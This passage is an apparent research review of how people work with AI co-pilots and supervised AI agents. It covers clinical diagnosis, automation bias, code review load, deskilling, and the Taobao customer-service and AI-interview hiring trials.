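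Pooling clinical studies doesn't yet give a firmer answer. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found ten eligible studies published by June 2025, but only two had data on diagnostic accuracy. The pooled estimate was too imprecise to rule out either severe harm or a very large benefit.

### From written cases to real patients

The scores for AI alone depend on a good deal of human work, because someone had already questioned and examined the patient, ordered tests and written up the relevant facts. A clinic that removed its doctors would need another way to do this. LUMS, the university where Qazi works, reports that physicians still outperformed the AI in 31% of the written cases in his trial, and that these cases involved warning signs and contextual factors.

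In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with virtual patients. An AI assistant listened to the consultations and showed the doctor its suggestions in about half of them. The right diagnosis was among the doctor's top three in 62.3% of consultations without the suggestions and 74.6% of those with them. Doctors who saw the suggestions did about as well as the assistant alone, but the assistant's own diagnoses also relied on the doctors' questions. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the assistant.

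The assistant seemed to help most with the hardest cases and to do slight harm in the easiest. However, the researchers measured difficulty by how often unaided doctors had failed, so some cases will have looked hard because those doctors were unlucky. Doctors with the assistant would tend to do better on such cases even if it were useless. This weakens the evidence for switching the assistant on only for hard cases.

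With real patients, the benefit of AI advice can disappear. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, studied 660 visits to two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. A community health worker saw each patient and wrote a care plan, then revised it after reading feedback from a language model. A physician examined and treated the same patient independently, and later compared the two plans without knowing which was which. (The researchers used 491 of the visits for those ratings, because a software error had fixed the order of the plans in the earlier ones.)

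The health workers liked the advice and changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. Academic physicians who read the notes afterwards also preferred the revised plans. But the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement, and laboratory tests showed no significant increase in the detection of malaria, urinary infections or anaemia. If the researchers had relied only on reviewers reading notes, as earlier studies in working clinics did, they would have reported a success.

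The study didn't test the AI alone, but its results give little reason to think the AI would have done well. The AI's recommendations were about as likely to move a plan away from the physician's tests and prescriptions as towards them, and the health workers were only slightly better than chance at picking the helpful ones. The advice improved when the researchers gave the model the symptoms that the physicians had recorded, but only enough to close a small fraction of the gap between the health workers' plans and the physicians'.

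## Whether human reviewers catch the AI's mistakes

The user of a co-pilot and the supervisor of an AI agent both have to tell the AI's good output from its bad output, which the health workers in Kano struggled to do. Either person can make two kinds of error, even in the same afternoon. Over-reliance, also called automation bias, means following the AI's output when it is wrong. Under-reliance means rejecting or discounting it when it is right.

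### An impossible task

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which discussed industrial plants and flight decks where a computer ran the process and a person watched for trouble. When designers thought operators were unreliable, they automated whatever they could. They left the operators with the tasks that nobody knew how to automate, and asked them to check that the computer was working.

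Bainbridge thought people couldn't do this monitoring well, partly because attention fades. Experiments had found that even a highly motivated person can't watch a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can replace the watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making the operator keep a log doesn't help much, because "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". A worker who clicks "approve" 200 times a day may likewise not notice what they are approving.

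Bainbridge also pointed out that a company installs the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to judge whether those decisions are right. She called this an impossible task. Her argument is strongest when checking a decision means making it again, and weaker when a mistake is obvious, since a person who couldn't have written a program can still see that it crashes.

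Taking over is harder still, because by then something has usually gone wrong and the operator needs more skill than usual despite having had less practice. She also needs to know what has been happening. Operators of manual plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but a worker who takes over a failing customer chat may have only a few seconds.

### Starting from the AI's answer

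A reviewer who reads the AI's answer before considering the case tends to stay too close to that answer, which psychologists call anchoring. A well-written answer also influences what the reviewer checks. Suppose the online shop's co-pilot drafts a refusal for the cracked kettle, citing the 30-day rule. The worker checks the dates, confirms that the customer is four days late, and sends the refusal without opening the photograph.

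Reviewers' average accuracy can hide the harm of following the AI when it is wrong. If the AI is usually right, the benefit of following it in most cases will outweigh that harm. Researchers therefore need to score reviewers separately on the cases the AI got right and the cases it got wrong.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed participants GPT-5-mini's two likeliest answers, each with a short explanation, for the questions on which the model was least confident. This raised participants' accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI had got right, but by only 5.3 points on those it had got wrong, a gain that could be due to chance. The test had only 122 questions, so both figures are rough.

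The suggestions didn't make participants do worse on the questions the AI got wrong, but the second suggestion helped less than it could have. Participants fixated on the first suggestion and discounted the second, even when it was correct. On tedious questions, some used a suggestion as a shortcut instead of checking it.

Xu and colleagues also tried having GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine subtasks. People answered the subtasks the AI was unsure about, and the AI assembled the final answer. This method did not show the same gap between questions the AI had got right and wrong. Xu and colleagues attribute this to participants not having seen the AI's answers. However, they also describe showing participants the AI's proposed answers to the subtasks, so the explanation needs a cleaner test. Results varied widely between small sets of questions. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions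 about long texts and fell by 41.7 points on specialist science questions. It did not change on spotting deception, because the AI split a conversation about gardening, for example, into questions about gardening rather than about deception.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested which parts of an AI's work cause over-reliance. Paid online raters judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate. An AI fact-checker had already searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and reached a verdict. Separate groups, averaging 72 people each, saw different parts of this work. The results below are for 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was unsure.

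| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% (no detectable change) |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Clearly worse than without AI |
| The same, plus the AI's confidence | 84% | Clearly worse than without AI |
| Two opposing arguments | No detectable change | No detectable change |

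The fuller versions helped most when the AI was right and did most harm when it was wrong, so they made little difference overall. A verdict shown by itself did no detectable harm, but one shown with reasoning or a confidence score did, which suggests that people are more easily swayed by an answer that comes with support. Raters also under-relied on the AI, getting 14% of sentences wrong even when they saw its correct verdict and reasoning.

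### When the tool improves

Reviewers also decide how carefully to check. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, treats this as a choice between the effort of checking and the risk of being wrong. Suppose checking a job application always reveals the right answer, but a recruiter finds it worth the effort only if the AI has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. If that chance is 20%, she checks, and all her decisions are right. If the AI improves and the chance falls to 5%, she accepts its advice and gets 5% of her decisions wrong. The better AI has led to worse decisions, even though she weighed the effort against the risk sensibly.

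Real reviewers can't check perfectly, so Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters. Each assessed 44 applications for a job that required mathematical ability, and he scored their decisions against the applicants' results in an international skills survey. He randomly assigned each recruiter either an AI of a particular quality or no AI. Those with an AI knew how accurate it was and practised with it first.

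| AI's accuracy | Recruiters' correct decisions | Time per application |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72% | 20 seconds |
| About 75% | 75% | 30 seconds |
| About 85% | 74% | 19 seconds |
| Almost perfect | 85% | 19 seconds |

This experiment provides only thin evidence for its famous finding that people do better with a worse AI. The one-point difference between the recruiters with the 75% AI and those with the 85% AI could easily be due to chance. Recruiters with the weaker AI had a clearer lead on a scale that also counted their confidence, but even that result was borderline. Recruiters with the better AI did not spend detectably less time than those with no AI, while those with the weaker AI slowed down, so "falling asleep" is a slightly misleading description.

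Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the AI with 85% accuracy would have done about ten points better without the recruiters. Recruiters with good AI made slightly better decisions than recruiters with none, though the difference could again be due to chance. Collins quotes a popular book in which Ethan Mollick wrote that their decisions were worse. Collins also doubts that the main result would replicate, partly because the recruiters' instructions praised the better AI more warmly as well as giving it a higher accuracy figure.

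Dell'Acqua told the recruiters in the last row of the table that their AI was right more than 99% of the time, but they still got about 15% of their decisions wrong. They therefore lost far more accuracy by relying too little on the AI than the group with the 85% AI lost through any drop in effort. More experienced recruiters did better than less experienced ones with the weakest AI but worse with the almost perfect one, because they were more inclined to trust their own judgment.

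The anti-money-laundering analysts at IBM's client bank are a better example of falling effort than the recruiters, because they stopped questioning the AI's ratings within months. The recruiters worked for about an hour, which may be too short for people to become complacent.

### More than anyone can read

Volume can also weaken review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief wanted each developer's output, measured in pull requests, to double. Pull requests are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before they become part of the product. By April 2026, ten months later, the average developer's output had risen from about 21 to 44 a month. The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests with only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load on each reviewer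 doubled.

Reviewers coped mostly by approving more changes without comment. The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while her silent approvals roughly doubled. AI review tools did much of the remaining review.

| Share of code changes with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
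| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

The share of changes that developers later reverted, or undid, didn't rise. He and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it doesn't show that reviewers were still catching mistakes. Developers revert a change only when somebody notices a fault and decides to undo it rather than patch it. The revert rate wouldn't reflect a security hole that nobody has found, or code that works today but that nobody will be able to maintain.

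Bug fixes per developer grew faster than new features, and He and colleagues couldn't tell whether developers were repairing old faults or new ones made by AI. However, developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The flat revert rate might mean that the automated reviewers caught what people used to catch, or that human review had never prevented many reverts. A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read it closely and found nothing to say.

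Human review has also declined in public software projects for AI research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that people formally reviewed about 80% of changes with no trace of AI, and that the share was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for changes AI had helped write. Comments per line of code fell for both kinds. At He's company, by contrast, the share of changes that people reviewed fell overall, but AI-written changes were as likely to get a human review as other changes by the same developer in the same month, after adjusting for size.

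The same may be happening in office work. In *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, Tate and Yang draw on a panel of people from industry to argue that reviewers used to do about 20% of the work on a report and now do more than 80%. Somebody with little expertise can generate a plausible 50-page report in under half an hour, and an expert then spends hours correcting it or, when there are too many reports, leaves it uncorrected. These are impressions rather than measurements. Tate and Yang add that if the overworked experts resign, the junior staff who replace them may trust the AI more.

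### Losing the skill to notice

Bainbridge expected operators who only monitored to lose their skills. She also worried that the first people to monitor automated plants were relying on skills they had gained from years of manual control. The bank's loan desk relied on its experienced officers in the same way until they retired.

The best-known modern evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2025 paper by Budzyń and colleagues, covers 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI to highlight possible growths. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before the AI arrived and in 22.4% of those done without it in the three months after.

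Nobody assigned the AI at random, so the patients may have differed between the two periods, or detection may have been falling anyway. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who saw several reasons not to attribute the fall in detection to the AI alone.

A later trial in Norway found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjustment for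 differences between patients, the last figure was no better than the first, so these doctors had neither lost skill nor detectably learned from the AI.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. As Pedersen and colleagues point out, the Polish doctors were still using AI with other patients, while the Norwegians had stopped, so any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using AI. The experienced Norwegians also gained nothing from the AI, and doctors who never relied on a tool are unlikely to do much worse without it. The Norwegian estimate for experienced doctors is also imprecise enough to be consistent with a fall of about five points, nearly as large as the Polish one.

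Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' detection without AI did not decline after the AI was introduced, though the doctors may have improved with time. Reviewers could plausibly lose skill, but an employer can't assume that they will or estimate how much.

### What an imperfect reviewer is worth

Suppose an AI gets 5% of 1,000 outputs wrong, and a reviewer corrects 40% of the errors but wrongly changes 1% of the correct outputs.

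- The AI makes 1,000 × 0.05 = 50 errors.
- The reviewer corrects 50 × 0.40 = 20 of them, which leaves 30.
- She spoils 950 × 0.01 = 9.5 of the correct outputs.
- The total that remains is 30 + 9.5 = 39.5 errors.

Review has cut the number of errors by about a fifth. A manager who counts the reviewer's corrections but not the errors the reviewer introduced would put the reduction at two-fifths. At three minutes per output, the reviewer has spent 50 hours removing a net 10.5 errors, or nearly five hours per error.

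The next table changes one number at a time.

| AI's error rate | Share of errors caught | Errors without review | Errors with review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 50 | 39.5 |
| 5% | 20% | 50 | 49.5 |
| 2% | 40% | 20 | 21.8 |

If tiredness or volume halves the share of errors she catches, her review achieves almost nothing. If the AI improves until only 2% of its outputs contain errors, the same reviewer, working just as well, makes the results slightly worse. The break-even point is an error rate of about 2.4% (0.01 ÷ 0.41). Below that rate, she introduces more errors than she corrects. Review can still be worthwhile there if the errors she catches would do much more harm than the ones she introduces, as when a bank fears bad loans more than lost customers.

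### Remedies

Showing reviewers the AI's evidence instead of its answers has the best direct support. In Jain's study, it was the only version that helped when the AI was right without doing harm when it was wrong. Accuracy was 91.3% when the AI decided the cases it was confident about and people judged the rest using its evidence. It was 89.3% when people judged the rest without help, and 87.7% for the AI alone.

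The benefit didn't last. In a later round, raters from the same pool had become more practised, and their unaided accuracy across all the sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The evidence no longer gave them any detectable help, and the version with the AI's verdict and confidence now made them less accurate than they were without help. An employer who adopts this remedy should keep testing it against unaided work. The remedy also saves less time, since a loan officer who sees marked passages in the accounts must still work out what they mean.

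The evidence for having reviewers record their own judgement first is weaker. Jain and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which this reduced over-reliance. But it made no detectable difference in Everett's trial, and the kidney specialists, who answered first, still ignored much of the good advice they got. Someone who has committed to an answer may be reluctant to abandon it. The method therefore suits work where people accept too much of the AI's advice, and could do harm where they already reject too much of it. It does give the employer a record of how well people judge without the AI, which would show whether their skill was fading.

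Bainbridge suggested keeping operators' skills from fading by letting them control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impossible. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. At the bank, the AI could leave a figure blank when it can't read the accounts, instead of making a plausible guess that the officer would miss.

Reviewing only a sample gives people time to read carefully, but it can leave more errors than skimming everything. Suppose the reviewer of the 1,000 outputs reads only 200, chosen at random, and her extra care lets her catch 80% of the errors in them without introducing new ones. The sample contains about ten errors, so she removes eight and leaves 42, more than the 39.5 that remained when she skimmed all the outputs. If she could pick 200 outputs that contained 30 of the 50 errors, she would leave only 26.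 Sampling is a good way to measure an AI's error rate, but it removes many errors only if the organisation knows where they are likely to be. He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes may skip human review, and to keep track of the code that people no longer read.

Some employers might plant deliberate errors to keep reviewers alert. Bainbridge noted that people often suggested something similar for control rooms, but she thought artificially raising the computer's failure rate would be a mistake because operators would stop trusting it. Her objection is an argument rather than an experimental result, and employers might overcome it by telling reviewers about the planted errors. It is unclear whether reviewers would then become more alert in general or only better at spotting the planted kind.

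Planted errors are more clearly useful for measurement, because without them a company rarely knows what share of mistakes its reviewers catch. If it plants 50 errors and a reviewer finds 20, her catch rate is probably between 26% and 54%, provided the planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones. The company must also remove the 30 errors she missed before they reach anyone.

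## What trials in customer service and hiring found

Laboratory studies reveal little about what happens when mistakes that reviewers miss reach customers. Two randomised trials at Taobao, the main shopping site of the Chinese company Alibaba, provide better evidence. One tested a co-pilot and the other an AI agent. Customers gave slightly higher ratings when workers had the co-pilot, and much lower ratings when the agent handled their chats under supervision. Neither system clearly changed how often customers came back with the same problem.

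### A co-pilot for Taobao's newer workers

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,940 customer-service workers, all with less than a year in the job. They used text chat to handle cases involving returns, refunds, exchanges, repairs and shipping fees that a simpler chatbot had failed to resolve. For four weeks from 23 January 2024, Alibaba gave 2,895 randomly chosen workers a co-pilot built on its Qwen language models. The co-pilot suggested what the customer's problem was and what to do about it. The worker could send the suggestion with one click, edit it or ignore it.

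Ni and colleagues analysed about 2.56 million chats from those four weeks and the four weeks before. Workers with access to the co-pilot identified the problem 7.9% faster, saving about three seconds, and finished chats 1.1% sooner, saving about five seconds in a chat of nearly eight minutes. Average ratings rose by 0.042 from 3.46 on a five-point scale. About 38% of chats led to another contact about the same problem within three days, and the co-pilot did not change that rate.

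The effects are small partly because workers used a suggestion in only 21.5% of chats. To estimate the effect of using the co-pilot, Ni and colleagues essentially divided the change in ratings by the rise in usage that access caused, which gives about 0.18 points (0.042 ÷ 0.228). By the same method, using it shortened chats by 4.1%. The method assumes that the co-pilot changed nothing in chats where workers ignored it, which seems reasonable because workers who had it but never used it showed no detectable change.

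Customers also sent shorter messages and fewer pictures when workers used the co-pilot, and more often replied with a brief yes. This saves them effort if the diagnosis is right. But the customer with the cracked kettle needs her photograph to win an exception to the 30-day rule. If the worker opens by asking whether she wants to return an item late, she may just say yes and never send the photograph.

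The co-pilot gave workers no new powers, which Ni and colleagues suggest is why repeat contacts didn't fall. Alibaba's standard procedures determined what a worker could offer, with or without AI. A worker might diagnose a problem sooner but still not be allowed to fix it.

### Why the best workers did worse

The averages conceal large differences between workers. Ni and colleagues divided them into fifths by the ratings they had received before the trial.

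| Workers, by earlier ratings | Chats in which they used a suggestion | Effect of access on ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 39.3% | +0.81 |
| Second fifth | 25.3% | +0.19 |
| Third fifth | 21.9% | +0.08 |
| Fourth fifth | 18.0% | No detectable change |
| Highest fifth | 18.3% | −0.28 |

Repeat contacts also rose by 0.9 percentage points for the highest fifth, and didn't change detectably for anyone else.

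Taobao's workers handle between two and three customers at once, and Ni and colleagues think the co-pilot disrupted how the best workers switched between chats. When these workers used the co-pilot, they took 9% longer to reply and seemed to spend more time in other chats. The delays came later in the chat, after the co-pilot had helped with the diagnosis. The share of their customers who came back within ten minutes rose by 3.5 percentage points, as might happen if people gave up waiting and started again. Ni and colleagues found no sign that these workers received harder cases or worse suggestions, or that they were less careful about which suggestions they followed.

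The table probably exaggerates the differences, though. Some workers land in the lowest fifth through bad luck and others in the highest through good luck, so their ratings will tend to move back toward the average with or without a co-pilot. Among workers with the co-pilot, the lowest fifth's average rose from 2.18 to 2.98, and the estimated effect of the co-pilot is as large as that rise. This would mean that none of the rise was natural recovery, which is hard to believe. The estimate also implies that these workers would average about 4.3 if they used the co-pilot in every chat, above the 4.0 that the best workers averaged without it. The slower replies and quick repeat contacts are better evidence that something went wrong for the best workers, because Ni and colleagues didn't use those measures to rank them.

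### An AI agent with a supervisor

In the second trial, Alibaba let an AI agent talk to customers directly. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) covers 647 workers and 680,676 chats from August 2024. From 15 to 31 August, 302 randomly chosen workers supervised the agent as it handled standard chats, and answered the rest themselves. The other 345 workers answered all their chats themselves. Only 5.8% of chats were standard enough for the agent, and more than half of those it took were about payments.

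The agent worked out the customer's problem, asked questions and applied Alibaba's standard procedures. One algorithm monitored the chat for signs of frustration and another for requests the agent couldn't handle. Either could escalate the chat to the supervisor, who could also take over at any time.

The standard chats became about 15.5% shorter. (Wang and colleagues give 16.8%, but that is a difference in logarithms, which overstates the percentage fall.) Ratings of these chats fell by 0.412 points. Repeat contacts within seven days rose by 2.3 percentage points, a change that could be due to chance. With hourly instead of daily data, the rise was 2.5 percentage points and statistically significant. The agent may therefore have left slightly more problems unsolved.

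The supervisors did better than the other workers on the chats left to people. Ratings rose by 0.091, and the chats were 1.8% shorter. Supervisors switched away from these customers less often, apparently because the agent had taken some of their other work. Their pay may also have encouraged this, since Alibaba paid a quality bonus on the chats that only people could handle but paid for standard chats by volume.

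Across all chats, ratings rose by a statistically insignificant 0.055. This is close to what the two separate effects imply, a rise of 0.091 in 94.2% of chats and a fall of 0.412 in the other 5.8%. If those effects stayed the same as the AI agent took on more work, the overall effect would turn negative once it handled more than about 18% of chats. They would probably change, because taking more work off people might help the remaining customers more. But a company that looks only at its overall average during a small pilot could easily miss a large drop among the customers who deal with the AI.

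### Four ways the agent's chats ended

A customer might ask an AI agent why her refund was less than she paid. If she then mentions that somebody else has used her account, the agent can't handle her request, and the chat goes to a person as a technical escalation. If the agent keeps telling her that the refund is complete and she loses patience, the chat becomes an emotional escalation. The person supervising the chat may also notice trouble and step in before either escalation algorithm does. Otherwise, the agent finishes the chat alone.

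To compare these outcomes, Wang and colleagues matched each of 11,069 chats that the agent started with one that a worker in the other group handled alone. They matched the chats on the kind of problem, the mood and urgency of the customer's first message, and the customer's and worker's histories.

| How the chat ended | Share of chats | Length | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical escalation | 44.1% | 21% longer | No detectable change | No detectable change |
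| Emotional escalation | 8.6% | 50% longer | +6.0 percentage points | −0.93 |
| Worker chose to take over | 12.3% | 10% longer | −3.2 percentage points (could be chance) | −0.52 |
| No escalation | 35.0% | 48% shorter | No detectable change | −0.86 |

Supervisors handled the technical escalations successfully, though it took time. Customers were about as satisfied as if they had talked to a person throughout, and no more likely to return.

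Emotional escalations had the worst results, but they were too rare to explain most of the fall in ratings. Weighting each row's fall by its share of chats attributes about a fifth of the total to emotional escalations and about two-thirds to chats with no escalation. Even if supervisors had satisfied every angry customer, the agent's ratings would therefore have remained well below people's.

In the unescalated chats, customers got their answers in about half the time and came back no more often than after talking to a person, but they still gave much lower ratings. Wang and colleagues think customers disliked the agent's way of communicating, but they didn't test this. Customers might also have given the agent lower ratings because it was a machine.

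Even with matching, these comparisons are less reliable than the randomised ones, because each chat's row in the table depends on what happened during the chat. Every emotional escalation involves a customer who became upset, whereas many customers in the matched chats will have stayed calm. Some of those who became upset with the agent would have become upset with a person too, so the 0.93-point fall probably overstates the harm the agent did. The comparison for unescalated chats is probably biased in the agent's favour, because neither the algorithms nor the supervisor detected serious trouble in these chats, so they were likely to receive better ratings than average.

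### Why late takeovers failed

The averages Wang and colleagues report imply that customers had nearly seven exchanges with the agent before the algorithm escalated a chat because the customer was angry (an emotional escalation). They had about three before a technical escalation, and between three and four before a worker chose to take over. Customers' messages also showed that their mood had worsened more by the time of an emotional escalation than by the time of the other two kinds of handover.

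The supervisors put slightly less effort into emotional escalations. They sent about nine messages, compared with ten after other kinds of takeover, and replied more slowly than when they had stepped in by choice. A language model used to assess the transcripts rated them proactive in 44% of emotional escalations and 57% of the others. It also rated them lower for seeking information and offering solutions, but about the same for empathy.

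Wang and colleagues suggest that workers try less hard when they think a customer is already lost, which would help explain why repeat contacts rose and ratings fell. But the differences in effort are fairly small, so much of the damage may have occurred before the supervisor arrived. She also had to work out what had happened while somebody waited for her to fix it, a difficulty Bainbridge described in control rooms.

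Earlier takeover looks better in the data, but Alibaba didn't assign the timing at random, and workers may have stepped in early on chats they thought they could save. A company could test the timing by making the frustration alarm more sensitive for a random half of its chats. It would also have to account for supervisors taking over some chats that the agent would have finished well on its own.

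Alibaba could instead have some workers only supervise the AI. They might notice customers' frustration sooner, but they would spend their days with people the AI had already annoyed and might gradually lose touch with ordinary cases. Alibaba would also lose the improvement in the other chats that came from having the same people do both jobs. Wang and colleagues describe this choice but did not test it.

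### The two trials side by side

| | Co-pilot trial | AI agent trial |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided | The worker | The agent, unless a worker took over |
| Trial period | 23 January to 19 February 2024 | 15 to 31 August 2024 |
| Workers | 5,940, all with under a year's service | 647, with about a year's service on average |
| Chats studied | About 2.56 million, all after-sales | 680,676 of all kinds, 5.8% of them suitable for the agent |
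| Chat length | 1.1% shorter | 15.5% shorter for standard chats, 1.8% shorter for the rest |
| Ratings | +0.042 | −0.412 for standard chats, +0.091 for the rest |
| Repeat contacts | No change within three days | No significant change within seven days |

The table doesn't show that Taobao's customers preferred the augmented-intelligence model to the automation model, because the two trials involved different workers, at different times, handling different kinds of query. The agent took mostly payment queries, while the co-pilot helped with returns and refunds. The co-pilot's figures also include the many chats in which workers ignored it, whereas every standard chat in the other trial started with the agent. To compare the models directly, Alibaba would have to randomly assign the same kinds of chat to either a worker with a co-pilot or a supervised agent.

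Alibaba released the co-pilot to all its workers the day after the first trial ended. Some of the people who competed with the agent in August may therefore have used the co-pilot, although only about an eighth of the agent's chats were about the after-sales problems it was built for.

Both papers appeared in 2026, but the AI they describe dates from 2024. The agent needed a person in 65% of its chats, and a current model would probably need one less often. It is harder to predict whether customers would rate a current model more highly. When the 2024 agent finished a chat alone, customers were no more likely to return for more help than after a chat with a person, so an agent that solves more problems might still get poor ratings.

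### A co-pilot for software support

Taobao's co-pilot saved about five seconds per chat, but a similar tool at an American software company saved nearly four minutes. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 agents, most of them in the Philippines, who gave technical support to small businesses. Their chats lasted about 40 minutes, mostly spent finding out what was wrong, so AI could help them much more than it could help an agent handling a short refund query.

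The co-pilot used GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, trained further on the company's support chats. This training gave extra weight to chats handled by the company's best workers. The co-pilot suggested replies and linked to technical documents. Workers followed 38% of its suggestions on average.

Workers solved 15% more problems per hour, up from about 2.0 to 2.3. They finished each chat in 8.5% less time and handled more chats at once. The share of problems solved and customer satisfaction did not change detectably. The least skilled fifth of workers solved 36% more problems per hour, while the most skilled fifth had no significant gain in output and did slightly worse on both measures of quality. This resembles the pattern at Taobao, but luck is a less likely explanation here because output rose among workers of all levels instead of converging on the average.

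This study is weaker than the Taobao trials in one respect, because managers decided which workers got the co-pilot and when. The company introduced it gradually in late 2020 and early 2021, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the change in workers' results after they got it with the change among those who didn't have it yet. If managers gave it first to people who were about to improve anyway, the gain would look too large. A small randomised pilot gave similar results, but the researchers had no data on its control group, so they compared its participants with all the other workers.

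New workers also improved faster with the co-pilot, performing as well after two months as those without it did after more than six. When the software failed for a few hours, workers who had used it for some time still finished chats faster than before they had it, particularly if they had followed its suggestions closely. This suggests that they had learned from the co-pilot, whereas the Polish colonoscopy study pointed towards a loss of skill. However, failures were rare and may have coincided with unusual chats.

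The best workers followed the co-pilot's suggestions more and more over time, even though this made their chats slightly worse. This could eventually weaken the co-pilot too, since its developers train it on those workers' chats. If they mostly repeat its suggestions, it will have fewer new solutions to learn from. Brynjolfsson and colleagues saw no such decline during their study.

### An AI interviewer and a human decider

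Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested a third arrangement, in which an AI gathers the information and a person decides. They worked with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm that hires customer-service staff in the Philippines. Between March and June 2025, the firm randomly assigned 67,056 applications to an interview with a recruiter, a telephone interview with an AI, or a choice between the two. The AI told applicants at the start that it was an AI. In every case, a recruiter reviewed the interview and written test results, then decided whether to make an offer.

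| Share of all applicants who | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Were still employed a month later | 4.62% | 5.42% |

The AI increased job offers by 12%, job starts by 18% and one-month retention by 17%. More of the firm's recruiters had expected the AI to do worse than had expected it to do better.

Recruiters do not appear to have made more offers by lowering their standards. About 82% of the people who started work were still there a month later, whether an AI or a person had interviewed them. In a 2026 version of the study, Jabarian and Henkel report that people hired after AI interviews were no less productive.

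The researchers think the AI helped mainly by being more consistent. Half of its interviews covered at least ten of the 14 topics on the recruiters' list, compared with a quarter of human interviews. Recruiters often ended an interview early when they thought the applicant was unsuitable.

The result may have another explanation, because the trial changed two things at once. Recruiters judged the interviews they conducted themselves, while AI interviews went to a recruiter who had never spoken to the applicant. A recruiter reading a transcript may be more generous, or fairer, than one who has just sat through an awkward conversation. The firm could separate the two effects by having one recruiter conduct the interview and another judge it.

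Applicants rated the firm about equally well after both kinds of interview, although they found the AI less natural. Of those the AI had interviewed, 3.3% reported gender discrimination, compared with 6.0% of those a recruiter had interviewed, but only 14% of those who received the survey completed it. Given a choice, 78% of applicants picked the AI. They tended to have lower test scores than those who picked a recruiter, so a firm that offers the choice can't judge the AI by comparing the two groups.

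The AI also had drawbacks. About 5% of its interviews ended because the applicant didn't want to talk to an AI, and 7% had technical failures. According to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, recruiters took about twice as long to review the AI's interviews as their own. A longer AI interview may put off more people. In *Better Together* (2025), an experiment with real job openings, only 1,108 of 4,323 applicants completed an AI interview that lasted 30 to 40 minutes, though some would no doubt have skipped an interview with a person too.

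The results may not apply to other kinds of hiring. They come from one provider, one labour market and one type of job, as *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) notes. The interviews last 10 to 20 minutes and follow a guide. Jabarian and Henkel also cite research in which AI callers were worse than people at collecting debts, a job that depends more on persuasion than on gathering facts. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory role at the recruitment firm after the study ended.

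### What speed, ratings and repeat contacts can hide

None of the usual measures in customer service records whether the company made the right decision. The online shop could easily be misled by them:

| What happens to a refund claim | Chat | Likely rating | Repeat contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI pays a customer who isn't entitled to a refund | Short | High | No |
| AI rightly refuses, and the customer comes back to argue | Short | Low | Yes |
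| AI wrongly refuses, and the customer gives up | Short | Low or none | No |
| Worker spends 20 minutes finding that the refund is due | Long | High | No |

An agent that paid every claim would do well on all three measures until somebody looked at the accounts.

A chat can be short because the AI solved the problem or because the customer gave up. Its length also measures the customer's time, which may differ greatly from the company's costs. In the agent trial, the supervisor could spend very little time on a chat that wasn't escalated, but had to read what had already happened in one that was. To find out how much labour it saves, a company should measure problems solved per paid hour, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues did, and include the hours people spend supervising.

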